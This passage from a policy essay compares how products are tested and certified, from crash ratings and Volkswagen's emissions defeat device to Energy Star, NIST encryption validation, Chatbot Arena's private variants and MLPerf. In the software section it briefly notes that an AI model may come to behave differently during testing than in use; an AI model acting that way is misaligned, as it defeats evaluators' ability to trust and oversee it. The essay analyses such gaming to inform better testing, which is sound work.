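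Makers regain some choice over testing when they can nominate their own cars, since a company confident of five stars has more reason to pay for a test. Euro NCAP's rules limit this choice. When a maker sponsors a model before its launch, Euro NCAP must publish the result within six months of the first deliveries. If the model is still unrated six months after the first registrations, a member organisation can take over and pay for the test. If a nominated model is about to be replaced, the maker can ask Euro NCAP to test the new version instead. That is reasonable for future buyers, but it leaves owners of the old version without a rating.

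Euro NCAP bases its rating on a single variant and won't test a second one during the official assessment, even if the second might do worse in a particular crash. Testing the best-seller informs the most buyers, but it is a poor way to find the weakest car in the range.

Both American programmes also rely partly on makers' own tests. NHTSA awards checkmarks for driver assistance, such as automatic braking, to cars whose makers attest that the system passes. It planned to verify these systems on only five models for 2025 and ten for 2026. IIHS accepts makers' test data for some ratings, under conditions set out in its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024). A maker new to the institute can submit data for only one kind of crash test, and only if IIHS has already tested the other side of the same car and rated it good. The maker must supply video and sensor readings, which IIHS destroys after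 deciding the rating. Outsiders therefore can't recheck the results from IIHS's files, though anyone with enough money could buy the car and repeat the test.

Makers can also influence the test before anyone buys a car. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies to its programme for 2026 models, but its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed the changes by a year after the industry's trade body asked for a delay. The makers had a fair complaint, because the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures. The trade body also objected to pass-or-fail grading, which it said gave makers little reason to improve gradually. NHTSA replied that the share of vehicles meeting its forward collision warning requirements rose from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023. Those figures support pass-or-fail grading, though falling equipment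 costs could explain part of the rise.

### The side that testers didn't crash

In 2012 IIHS introduced a test that simulates the front corner of a car hitting a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The car travels at 40 miles an hour into a rigid barrier that overlaps only a quarter of its width. The crash is demanding because the barrier misses the car's main energy-absorbing structures at the front, so the force goes into the wheel and towards the footwell. IIHS tested only the driver's side because a car doesn't always carry a passenger.

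Thirteen makers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016).

| Provisional passenger-side rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
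| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that the left and right sides of these two cars differed. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had much more intrusion on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only, a difference nobody could see.

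In all, four of the seven cars had a substantial structural difference between the two sides. The other three aren't evidence that their makers designed for the test. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, and it lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences in the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be due to chance. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) is the conference paper on this research. The sample was seven popular SUVs, each chosen because it had a good driver-side rating, so it can't show how common the problem was among all cars.

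IIHS had encouraged makers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so it would be unfair to call the weaker passenger side a trick. A company with limited engineering time had good reason to start with the seat that is always occupied. Still, some of these cars were sold years after the test began, with a good rating that buyers could easily have taken to cover both front seats.

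A further check suggests that the choice of test mattered. IIHS crashed the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4 in its older test, in which the barrier overlaps 40% of the car's width. Both did well enough for a good rating, though the RAV4 had done badly in the narrower test. Makers sell many of these models around the world, and testers in countries that drive on the left run the wider test on the opposite side, but only IIHS ran the narrower one. Two cars are a small sample, but the difference between the RAV4's two results is hard to explain if the maker had simply neglected passengers.

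IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and for 2018 it required a good or acceptable rating on that side for its highest award. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests earned a good rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). Most vehicles now earn one. The speed of the change suggests that makers could have protected both sides earlier, though some would have had to wait for a redesign.

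Again, makers had improved protection in the front, where the older frontal test placed its dummy, while protection in the rear lagged behind. In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, behind the driver.

Designing for a crash test can still save lives if the test resembles real crashes. In 14 years of crash records, IIHS found that drivers of models rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of models rated poor. A good rating in the driver-side corner test was associated with a 12% lower risk of death in frontal crashes of any type. Driving habits may explain some of these differences, but stronger cabins very likely explain some too.

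A rating gradually becomes less useful as more cars score well. By 2005 most vehicles were getting four or five stars from NHTSA, and the US Government Accountability Office warned in *Vehicle Safety* (2005) that the tests gave makers little incentive to improve further. NHTSA toughened its ratings for 2011 models. If a test never changes, everyone eventually gets the same score, but changing it often makes scores from different years hard to compare.

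### How Volkswagen passed a compulsory test

Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software designed to cheat on the federal emissions test. The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides, which harm health. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected official tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them.

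The test was easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds published in advance. The wheels turn, but nobody needs to steer. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The car ran cleanly when these matched the test and otherwise switched to a setting that made the emissions controls less effective.

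Researchers exposed the cheating without setting out to look for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run with low nitrogen oxide emissions. American limits were stricter, so it looked for cars that met them. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to later slides by the team's leaders (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

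The team tested three diesel cars in the spring of 2013, two of them Volkswagens. It used portable equipment that measures exhaust gases as the car drives, on routes in California chosen to cover varied conditions. One car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three went onto the rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory as well, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*

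WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the dirtier car emitted roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile. The EPA later put emissions at up to 40 times the standard for the smaller diesel engines and up to nine times for the larger ones.

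*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported high on-road emissions in May 2014. These did not yet prove cheating, since a fault or unusual driving might have caused them. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. On 3 September 2015 it admitted to California officials that it had used software legally known as a defeat device, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre.

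The admission depended on regulators' power to keep new cars off the market. California had retested the recalled cars and found that emissions were still too high. California and the EPA then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why. Outside testers who buy a car can publish embarrassing results, but they, like the university researchers, cannot block the sale of new models.

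The penalties were also possible only because the law set an emissions limit and banned defeat devices. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims by the EPA and the customs service. It had already agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement over the smaller engines.

Mandatory testing ensured that Volkswagen's diesels took the emissions test, but it did not stop the company from tailoring the cars to the test. Because the cars could not go on sale without passing, Volkswagen had a strong incentive to do so. A few weeks of driving with measuring equipment in the boot revealed more about the cars' emissions on the road than years of official passes had. But a voluntary test would have left the same incentive for any maker that wanted a good score, and regulators would have had no certificate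 to withhold.

### From the laboratory to the road

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. It told makers it might test any vehicle under conditions reasonably expected in normal use, which makes it much harder to write software that recognises every test.

Europe went further and made road measurements part of approval, a change it was already preparing before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined road tests of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, and most of its European data came from members of the European Commission group drafting the change. The requirement began to apply to new models in September 2017. At first it let a diesel emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for measurement uncertainty. Cars that were clean only in the laboratory could no longer pass, but the compromise shows that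 a compulsory test can adopt a stricter method and still set a lenient limit.

Test results can drift from reality without any illegal software, as official fuel consumption figures did in Europe. Under the old European laboratory test, makers could use permitted tolerances to their advantage, for example by testing at the warm end of the allowed temperature range. The ICCT estimated that real fuel use averaged less than 10% above the official figure for cars from 2001, and about 40% above it by the mid-2010s. Drivers probably did not change that much in 15 years, so a good part of the widening gap must have come from how makers prepared for the test.

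Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and later required new cars to carry meters that record their fuel use. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol cars registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel than their official figures, and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimated that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times as much as their official figures.

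These gaps are partly due to ordinary driving, not just gaming. People drive fast, use air conditioning and go out in winter, and no single laboratory figure can represent all of these conditions. The meters are valuable because they measure people's own cars in everyday use, and the maker has no separate test to prepare for.

### Where software is different

A crash test is worth its cost because the result applies to many thousands of nearly identical cars. The design also stays much the same for years, so NHTSA and IIHS can carry a rating over from one model year to the next. But if a company updates an AI model every week and a thorough test takes two months, the result will describe a version about eight updates old.

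Cars are starting to have this problem too. Euro NCAP now requires test cars to have the latest software and publishes the version number on its website. An owner can see whether the car's software has changed since the test, but not whether the newer version brakes as well as the tested one.

A carmaker cannot alter a car once a crash tester has taken it away, but the developer of a hosted AI model can replace the model without changing its name. Testers can keep a fixed copy of a downloadable model, and CAISI has tested some of these. However, other users can modify their own copies, so the test results may not describe the models they run.

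Waiting to test a product until it is on sale is also riskier with AI than with cars. Carmakers deliver a new model gradually and can recall it if a crash test goes badly. An AI developer can reach millions of people on the day of release, and once people have downloaded copies of a model, nobody can recall them.

Even the Volkswagen comparison is imperfect. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, so investigators had something definite to look for and a company to hold responsible. An AI model, however, may come to behave differently during testing without anyone programming it to.

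## Energy Star, privacy seals and encryption modules: how thoroughly the certifier checks

Volkswagen had to write special software to cheat on a compulsory emissions test. Cheating has been much easier with some voluntary labels, because the certifier largely accepted what applicants said. The theory of unravelling assumes that sellers can't lie, but if a certifier checks very little, a poor seller can get the same label as a good one, and may want it more. That produces adverse selection, in which worse firms are more likely to join. By contrast, American health plans with low scores tended to withdraw.

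Thorough checking can also cause delays. NIST reviews encryption products in such detail, and with so few staff, that a product can be out of date by the time NIST certifies it.

### A seal that dubious websites wanted

In the 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe for a seal certifying their privacy practices. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

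Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared TRUSTe-certified sites with other sites, using a sample of more than 500,000 of the most visited sites according to an internet provider's traffic figures. For a separate measure of trustworthiness, Edelman used SiteAdvisor, whose automated programs visited websites and looked for problems such as spam and unwanted software. By that measure, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

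Edelman (2006) explained that a dubious site gains more from the seal than a famous retailer, whose customers already trust it. Users who have seen the seal on dozens of legitimate sites will relax when they see it on another. The certifier's income also depended on how many certificates it issued, and it earned nothing by turning an applicant away.

The gap persisted when Edelman adjusted for popularity and site type, and when he looked only at "complex" commercial sites. These checks matter because a site that asks visitors to register has more use for a privacy seal and more opportunity to send them spam, which might explain part of the gap. A more serious objection is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor judged different things. A site could fully follow its privacy policy and still offer a download full of advertising software. The result is therefore better evidence of what a visitor could infer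 from the seal than of whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion and called its own certification process rigorous. On average, 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and all the successful ones had to make changes first. But a rejection rate depends on who applies as well as on how strict the certifier is. If every rejected applicant was untrustworthy, and so were 5.4% of those that passed, then about 17% of all applicants were untrustworthy. A certifier can reject many untrustworthy applicants and still certify a group that is less trustworthy than the web as a whole.

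In an earlier version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman compared TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal that had somewhat stricter requirements and did not show the same problem. Two certifiers are too few to isolate the effect of strictness, but the comparison suggests that lax checks caused the problem, rather than voluntary seals as such.

### Chemical companies that promised to do better

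The American chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry's public image was poor after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and the environment. At first no outsider checked whether they did, and the programme had no explicit penalties for members that didn't.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other American chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that factories must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

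The two findings point to different problems, adverse selection and moral hazard, which *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discussed separately. A certifier could reduce adverse selection, which concerns who joins, by screening applicants. It would have to keep checking members after they join to deal with moral hazard, where they enjoy the programme's good name without doing the work.

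However, membership did not necessarily reflect a choice about Responsible Care, because the association required its members to take part and many large producers had joined long before 1989. By the late 1990s it had fewer than 200 members, which made about 90% of the industry's basic chemicals, so the comparison was largely between big companies and small ones. The factories also estimated their own emissions, and members may have reported theirs more fully. These points weaken the case that heavy polluters joined to protect their reputations, but they do less to explain the slower improvement, since companies with high emissions usually have more easy cuts to make.

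Without a comparison group, the programme might have looked like a success. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper, the Chronicle, that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). An industry representative replied in the same article that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King's business school, the Tuck School of Business, later cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

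### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for products that use less energy than similar ones. The EPA introduced it in 1992, and the Department of Energy joined four years later. Manufacturers could ignore the label, but federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried it or a similar federal designation. Some buyers could also claim tax credits or rebates.

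The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star certification undercover. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. All four companies became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Every product met the requirements on paper, so a certifier could catch the fakes only by checking whether the claims were true.

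| Did the category require independent verification? | Submitted | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 2 | 3 |

Energy Star approved a fake computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a fake air cleaner, pictured as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached, and a fake petrol-powered clock radio about the size of a small generator. The clock radio went through an automated system that flagged products for review only if their energy figures were unusual. Its figures were plausible, so probably nobody read the description. Real companies later found two of the fake manufacturers on the Energy Star website and tried to order products from them.

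Both rejections resulted from independent verification. When GAO claimed that an institute had tested its ventilating fan, officials asked the institute, which had never heard of it. The air cleaner also needed outside confirmation that it met a safety standard, but officials accepted an emailed assurance from the fake company. A rule requiring an independent test was therefore useful only if officials contacted the tester.

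GAO showed what could get through certification but did not measure how many real products fell short of their labels. Officials pointed out that they tested some products after sale and that manufacturers tested one another's products. GAO did not examine either kind of testing. Competitors caught some problems. After complaints from rivals, the Department of Energy reached an agreement with LG on how to test certain refrigerators, and it later ordered LG to remove the label from some of them. But a competitor can test a product only once it is on sale, when customers may already have bought it.

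The EPA had planned to bring in laboratory testing for most categories in December 2009, before GAO published its findings. The embarrassment probably sped up the change. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* reported that the programme was overhauling its standards and certification. In spring 2010 the agencies ended automatic approval and began asking for laboratory reports. Joining is still voluntary, but since 2011 a manufacturer has had to get each product tested in a laboratory that the EPA recognises, and an outside certification body must review the results before the product can carry the label.

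### How an encryption product gets its certificate

NIST's validation of encryption is much stricter. It applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that scrambles data and manages the keys needed to read it. NIST runs the programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and tests modules against the FIPS 140 standard. Vendors that don't sell to governments can skip validation, although many private companies also insist on a certificate. US agencies that need encryption must use validated modules, and data protected by anything else counts as "unprotected plaintext", according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

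NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the steps:

1. The vendor signs a contract with an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module and examines its documents.
2. The laboratory sends NIST a report and a signed letter recommending validation. Some submissions also require a fee.
3. NIST makes a quick initial check and sends back any comments.
4. The module waits for a reviewer, who then examines the documents in full.
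5. The laboratory answers the reviewer's comments, sometimes after more testing.
6. After a final check, NIST assigns a certificate number and publishes the validation.

The vendor is the laboratory's customer, much as a bond issuer is the rating agency's. But the laboratory can't issue the certificate itself, and a government reviewer who has no contract with the vendor checks the laboratory's work. Energy Star lacked this safeguard in 2010. The review also causes most of the delay.

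### The queue

NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" in September 2020. In recent years testing and validation together could take up to two years, while software makers released new versions every few weeks or months, according to NIST's *Executive Summary*. NIST blamed limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. Lawlor (2025), in slides for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people. Anyone who sets a review period for frontier models also has to consider whether there are enough reviewers to meet it.

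The number of modules in process has fallen since the summer of 2026. The figures below come from Lawlor, two archived copies of NIST's list (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) and the current list (NIST's *Modules In Process List*).

| Date | Modules in process |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 |
| 10 August 2026 | 217 |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 |

A shorter list could mean that fewer vendors applied, so the dates beside each module are more informative. Of the 172 modules that NIST displayed on 30 November, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer. Nine had joined the queue on or after 28 October. The other four, all from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025, one of them for almost 16 months, and NIST lists no reason for the delay.

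Modules that joined the list earlier waited much longer. An Intel module that joined in June 2025 waited 250 days for its review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The same archive shows that an Amazon module waited 329 days and reached the final check after more than a year.

A module that gets a reviewer sooner can still wait months for its certificate. SafeLogic's new module went to NIST on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). More than six months later it was still on the list, and NIST was considering the laboratory's replies to its comments. Laboratories can also hold up the process. On 30 November, 65 of the 172 modules were back with their laboratories for corrections or answers.

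### The 2026 change of standard

The backlog mattered more in 2026 because the remaining certificates under an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a "historical" list after 21 September. Agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems but not in new ones. NIST had begun validating modules against the new version, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020, and later stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2.

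Many vendors did not have a replacement ready. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services for agencies, wrote that laboratories were still testing 234 modules in July, on top of those already at NIST. It gave cloud companies three options but said it could not and would not help them decide. They could switch to a module with a 140-3 certificate, stay on the old one, or move early to a new one that was still in the queue. A company that chose either of the last two had to record it as an open vulnerability.

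### The old certified version or the new patched one

A certificate covers a particular version of a module. If the developer fixes a security flaw, the fixed version has no certificate until it has been validated. Federal agencies must use validated encryption and must also fix known flaws, and sometimes they can't do both. To show how serious such flaws can be, FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) gave the example of Heartbleed, a mistake in a very widely used encryption library that let attackers read data from a server's memory.

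In January 2025 FedRAMP adopted a policy of generally preferring a patched encryption module without a certificate to a certified one with a known flaw. It reasoned that many updates leave the tested encryption functions unchanged, so most of the assurance from the original test carries over. But a patch can introduce a weakness that testing would have caught, and the certified version may be safer if the company has already blocked the known flaw in some other way.

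The policy still requires testing. Companies that install updates to a validated module must show that each major new version is submitted to NIST within six months of release. Newer rules in FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) also accept updates to validated modules. But if an update adds an encryption algorithm that NIST has never validated, the old certificate doesn't cover it.

This is a sensible way to handle version drift, but it depends on the tester knowing which parts of a product have changed. An encryption patch may alter only a few lines of code, but further training of an AI model can change its behaviour on tasks the developer wasn't trying to affect. A tester therefore has less reason to assume that an earlier result still holds.

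Certification can lag behind new releases even when a vendor submits promptly. In February 2026, version 1.0.0 of an encryption module for the Go programming language was still under review at NIST, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026). By then a later version, 1.26.0, had passed NIST's separate tests of its algorithms. Those tests are automated, so a developer can run them for every release.

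### Ways to shorten the wait

NIST first tried checking less thoroughly. In June 2024 it began issuing interim certificates, valid for two years instead of five, for modules that had joined the queue before that January. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) explained that these certificates gave less assurance because the reviews were less rigorous. atsec, a testing laboratory, thought the queue had much improved as a result, but Lawlor wrote a year later that the measure had not significantly cut waiting times. In October 2025 NIST told laboratories it would narrow its reviews of some simpler modules, aiming to eliminate the queue by mid-2026. It missed that target, though the line for a reviewer is now short for most modules.

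The longer-term plan is automation. Laboratories have been submitting long reports for people to read, but under the new system they send test evidence in a standard format that a computer can check for gaps before a reviewer sees it. The system also identifies which of the standard's requirements apply to each type of module, so that laboratories and reviewers don't have to argue over them. NIST has been bringing these tools into regular use during 2026.

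*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis et al., 2026) still calls for a person to check that each submission makes sense, for example to catch a network switch, which is hardware, that a laboratory has entered as software. Energy Star's automated system approved a petrol-powered clock because it lacked that kind of check.

The project started with modules submitted for their first certificate. Celi and colleagues planned a later phase for submissions that only fix a security flaw, so for now vendors with an urgent patch benefit least from the automation.

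## AI leaderboards and MLPerf: choosing which version to submit

An encryption certificate covers one version of a module, which the vendor must identify. AI leaderboards have been less strict about versions. On the best-known one, a developer could have many variants of a model scored privately and make only one public. The published scores can then mislead even if every developer takes part, because each company chooses which variant's score to publish.

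### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project. Developers and journalists have treated its ranking as close to official, though it is not a government body. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. It gives each language model a positive number for its strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, then

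*P*(first model wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat a model with strength 1 in 75% of votes. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a score. On its scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Two models can be compared without facing each other, provided they have faced some of the same opponents.

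The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, but they are not if a developer collects several samples and keeps only the best.

### The variants before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They began asking questions when one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

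"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of private variants, so outsiders did not know how many Meta had discarded.

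When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the entry that scored highly on Arena's leaderboard was a different model from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

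### What ten attempts are worth

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants. The random errors in their scores follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of scores landing within 10 points of the truth. Any one variant has roughly a one-in-six chance of scoring more than 10 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%. If the developer publishes only the best score, it will be about 15 points too high on average.

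| Equally good variants scored | Average gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

When a developer tests several versions of a model and submits only the best, most of the gain in score comes from the first few versions. Milgrom's sceptical buyer could correct for this kind of selection because he knows how many results the salesman started with, but a leaderboard reader usually doesn't know how many versions the developer tested.

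An error of 10 points in a model's score is realistic. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the typical error is about 10 points. The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

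Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who submits several times and keeps the best score is exploiting that noise.

The researchers' simulations are less convincing. In one place the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that such figures depend entirely on how much variation the researchers built in. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a gain of 100 points from ten variants needs a spread of about 65 points, far more than voting noise would produce. The variants would have to differ in quality, and it is not wrong for a developer to pick a better model to release.

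Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. The gain does shrink, because luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to the new ones. If a winning variant was overrated by 15 points on its first 2,000 votes, another 2,000 would cut the expected excess to about 7.5. However, new votes can correct only the score of the model that receives them. Had Arena kept collecting votes on Meta's customised entry, it would have measured that model very precisely, but nobody could download it.

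### Who gets the questions

Private testing also gives a developer the questions that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. Developers that test more variants receive more questions, and Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka.

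Arena called the paper's figure for open models badly wrong and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about labels, because the paper counted "open-source" models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), for a combined share of 38.6%.

The questions Arena's visitors ask are useful to developers because some recur. About 7% of those asked in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and tested each on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena's visitors, with another AI model as the judge.

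| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against a Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's wins more than doubled while its general knowledge fell slightly. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model much better at Arena's kind of question without making it better at everything else. Arena pointed out that no people voted in the experiment, so it does not show how far a model would rise on the live leaderboard.

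### What Arena changed

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine. But a company with 27 variants to submit still benefits more from this policy than a university with one.

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026.

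| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Arena sends private results to the developer, which may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at once | Not adopted. Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
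| Show models to visitors fairly | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments, and Arena reweights the votes |
| Disclose which models it retires | Adopted, with a public list |

Other changes deal with the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer that wants an early score for a model must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. Since September 2025, Arena has tagged any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena originally proposed the tag only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule covers more cases, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

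Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or withhold the score. Private variants are exempt, and developers choose among these. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which copies Arena's announcements, lists no change to private testing between early November and 3 December 2026.

### Why compulsion alone would not help

If a law required every model on sale to have an official score, a company could comply by having ten variants scored and releasing the one with the best result. The table would include every developer and product, but this company's score would be about 15 points too high. It would be expected to outrank a rival whose model was truly 10 points better but was tested only once.

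To prevent companies from testing many versions and reporting only the best result, the testing body has to record every attempt, including abandoned ones, much as advance registration of drug trials reveals those that are never published. The record must also link each attempt to the company, because a developer can give every variant a new name. Retesting the released version would also work, but only if someone checks that the company didn't repeat that test until it got a result it liked. A voluntary test with a complete record of attempts could therefore be more informative than a compulsory test without one.

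### MLPerf: the same task for everyone

MLPerf is a set of voluntary speed tests for AI hardware and software, run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its training tests time how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality, and its inference tests measure how fast a system produces answers from a trained model. Companies run the tests on their own machines and send in the results, so they can do as many practice runs as they like.

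In MLPerf's closed division, entrants must use an equivalent model and reach the same accuracy, so differences in speed come from the hardware and its supporting software. The open division lets entrants change the model, which allows more new ideas but makes results harder to compare. MLCommons also labels entries by whether customers can already get the system. Such labels would have helped readers of NIST's face recognition results, where many entries were prototypes.

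MLPerf entrants review one another's submissions before the results are published. Rivals have the knowledge and the motive to find rule violations. For training tests, entrants must also run each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest, so that one lucky run doesn't determine the score.

Rules on quoting results make some of the remaining selection visible. In November, Koparkar (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that NVIDIA's newest system did over ten times as much work per watt as the previous one. In the small print, Koparkar identified the two entries, noted that the newer one still awaited verification, and gave the response speed at which NVIDIA had compared them. Readers can therefore look up the results at other speeds to see whether the advantage holds.

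### Who entered in 2026, and for what

The April 2026 inference round, version 6.0, had 24 participating organisations. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) called that a record, but *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (insideHPC, 2025) had reported 27 in the previous round.

| Company | Entry in the April 2026 inference round |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The only chip platform with results on all the new tests |
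| AMD | Took part, but skipped the test using the DeepSeek-R1 model |
| Intel | Took part, with different systems and tests from its rivals |
| Google | Did not enter its own current chip |
| Red Hat, a software company | Four tests, on NVIDIA and AMD chips |

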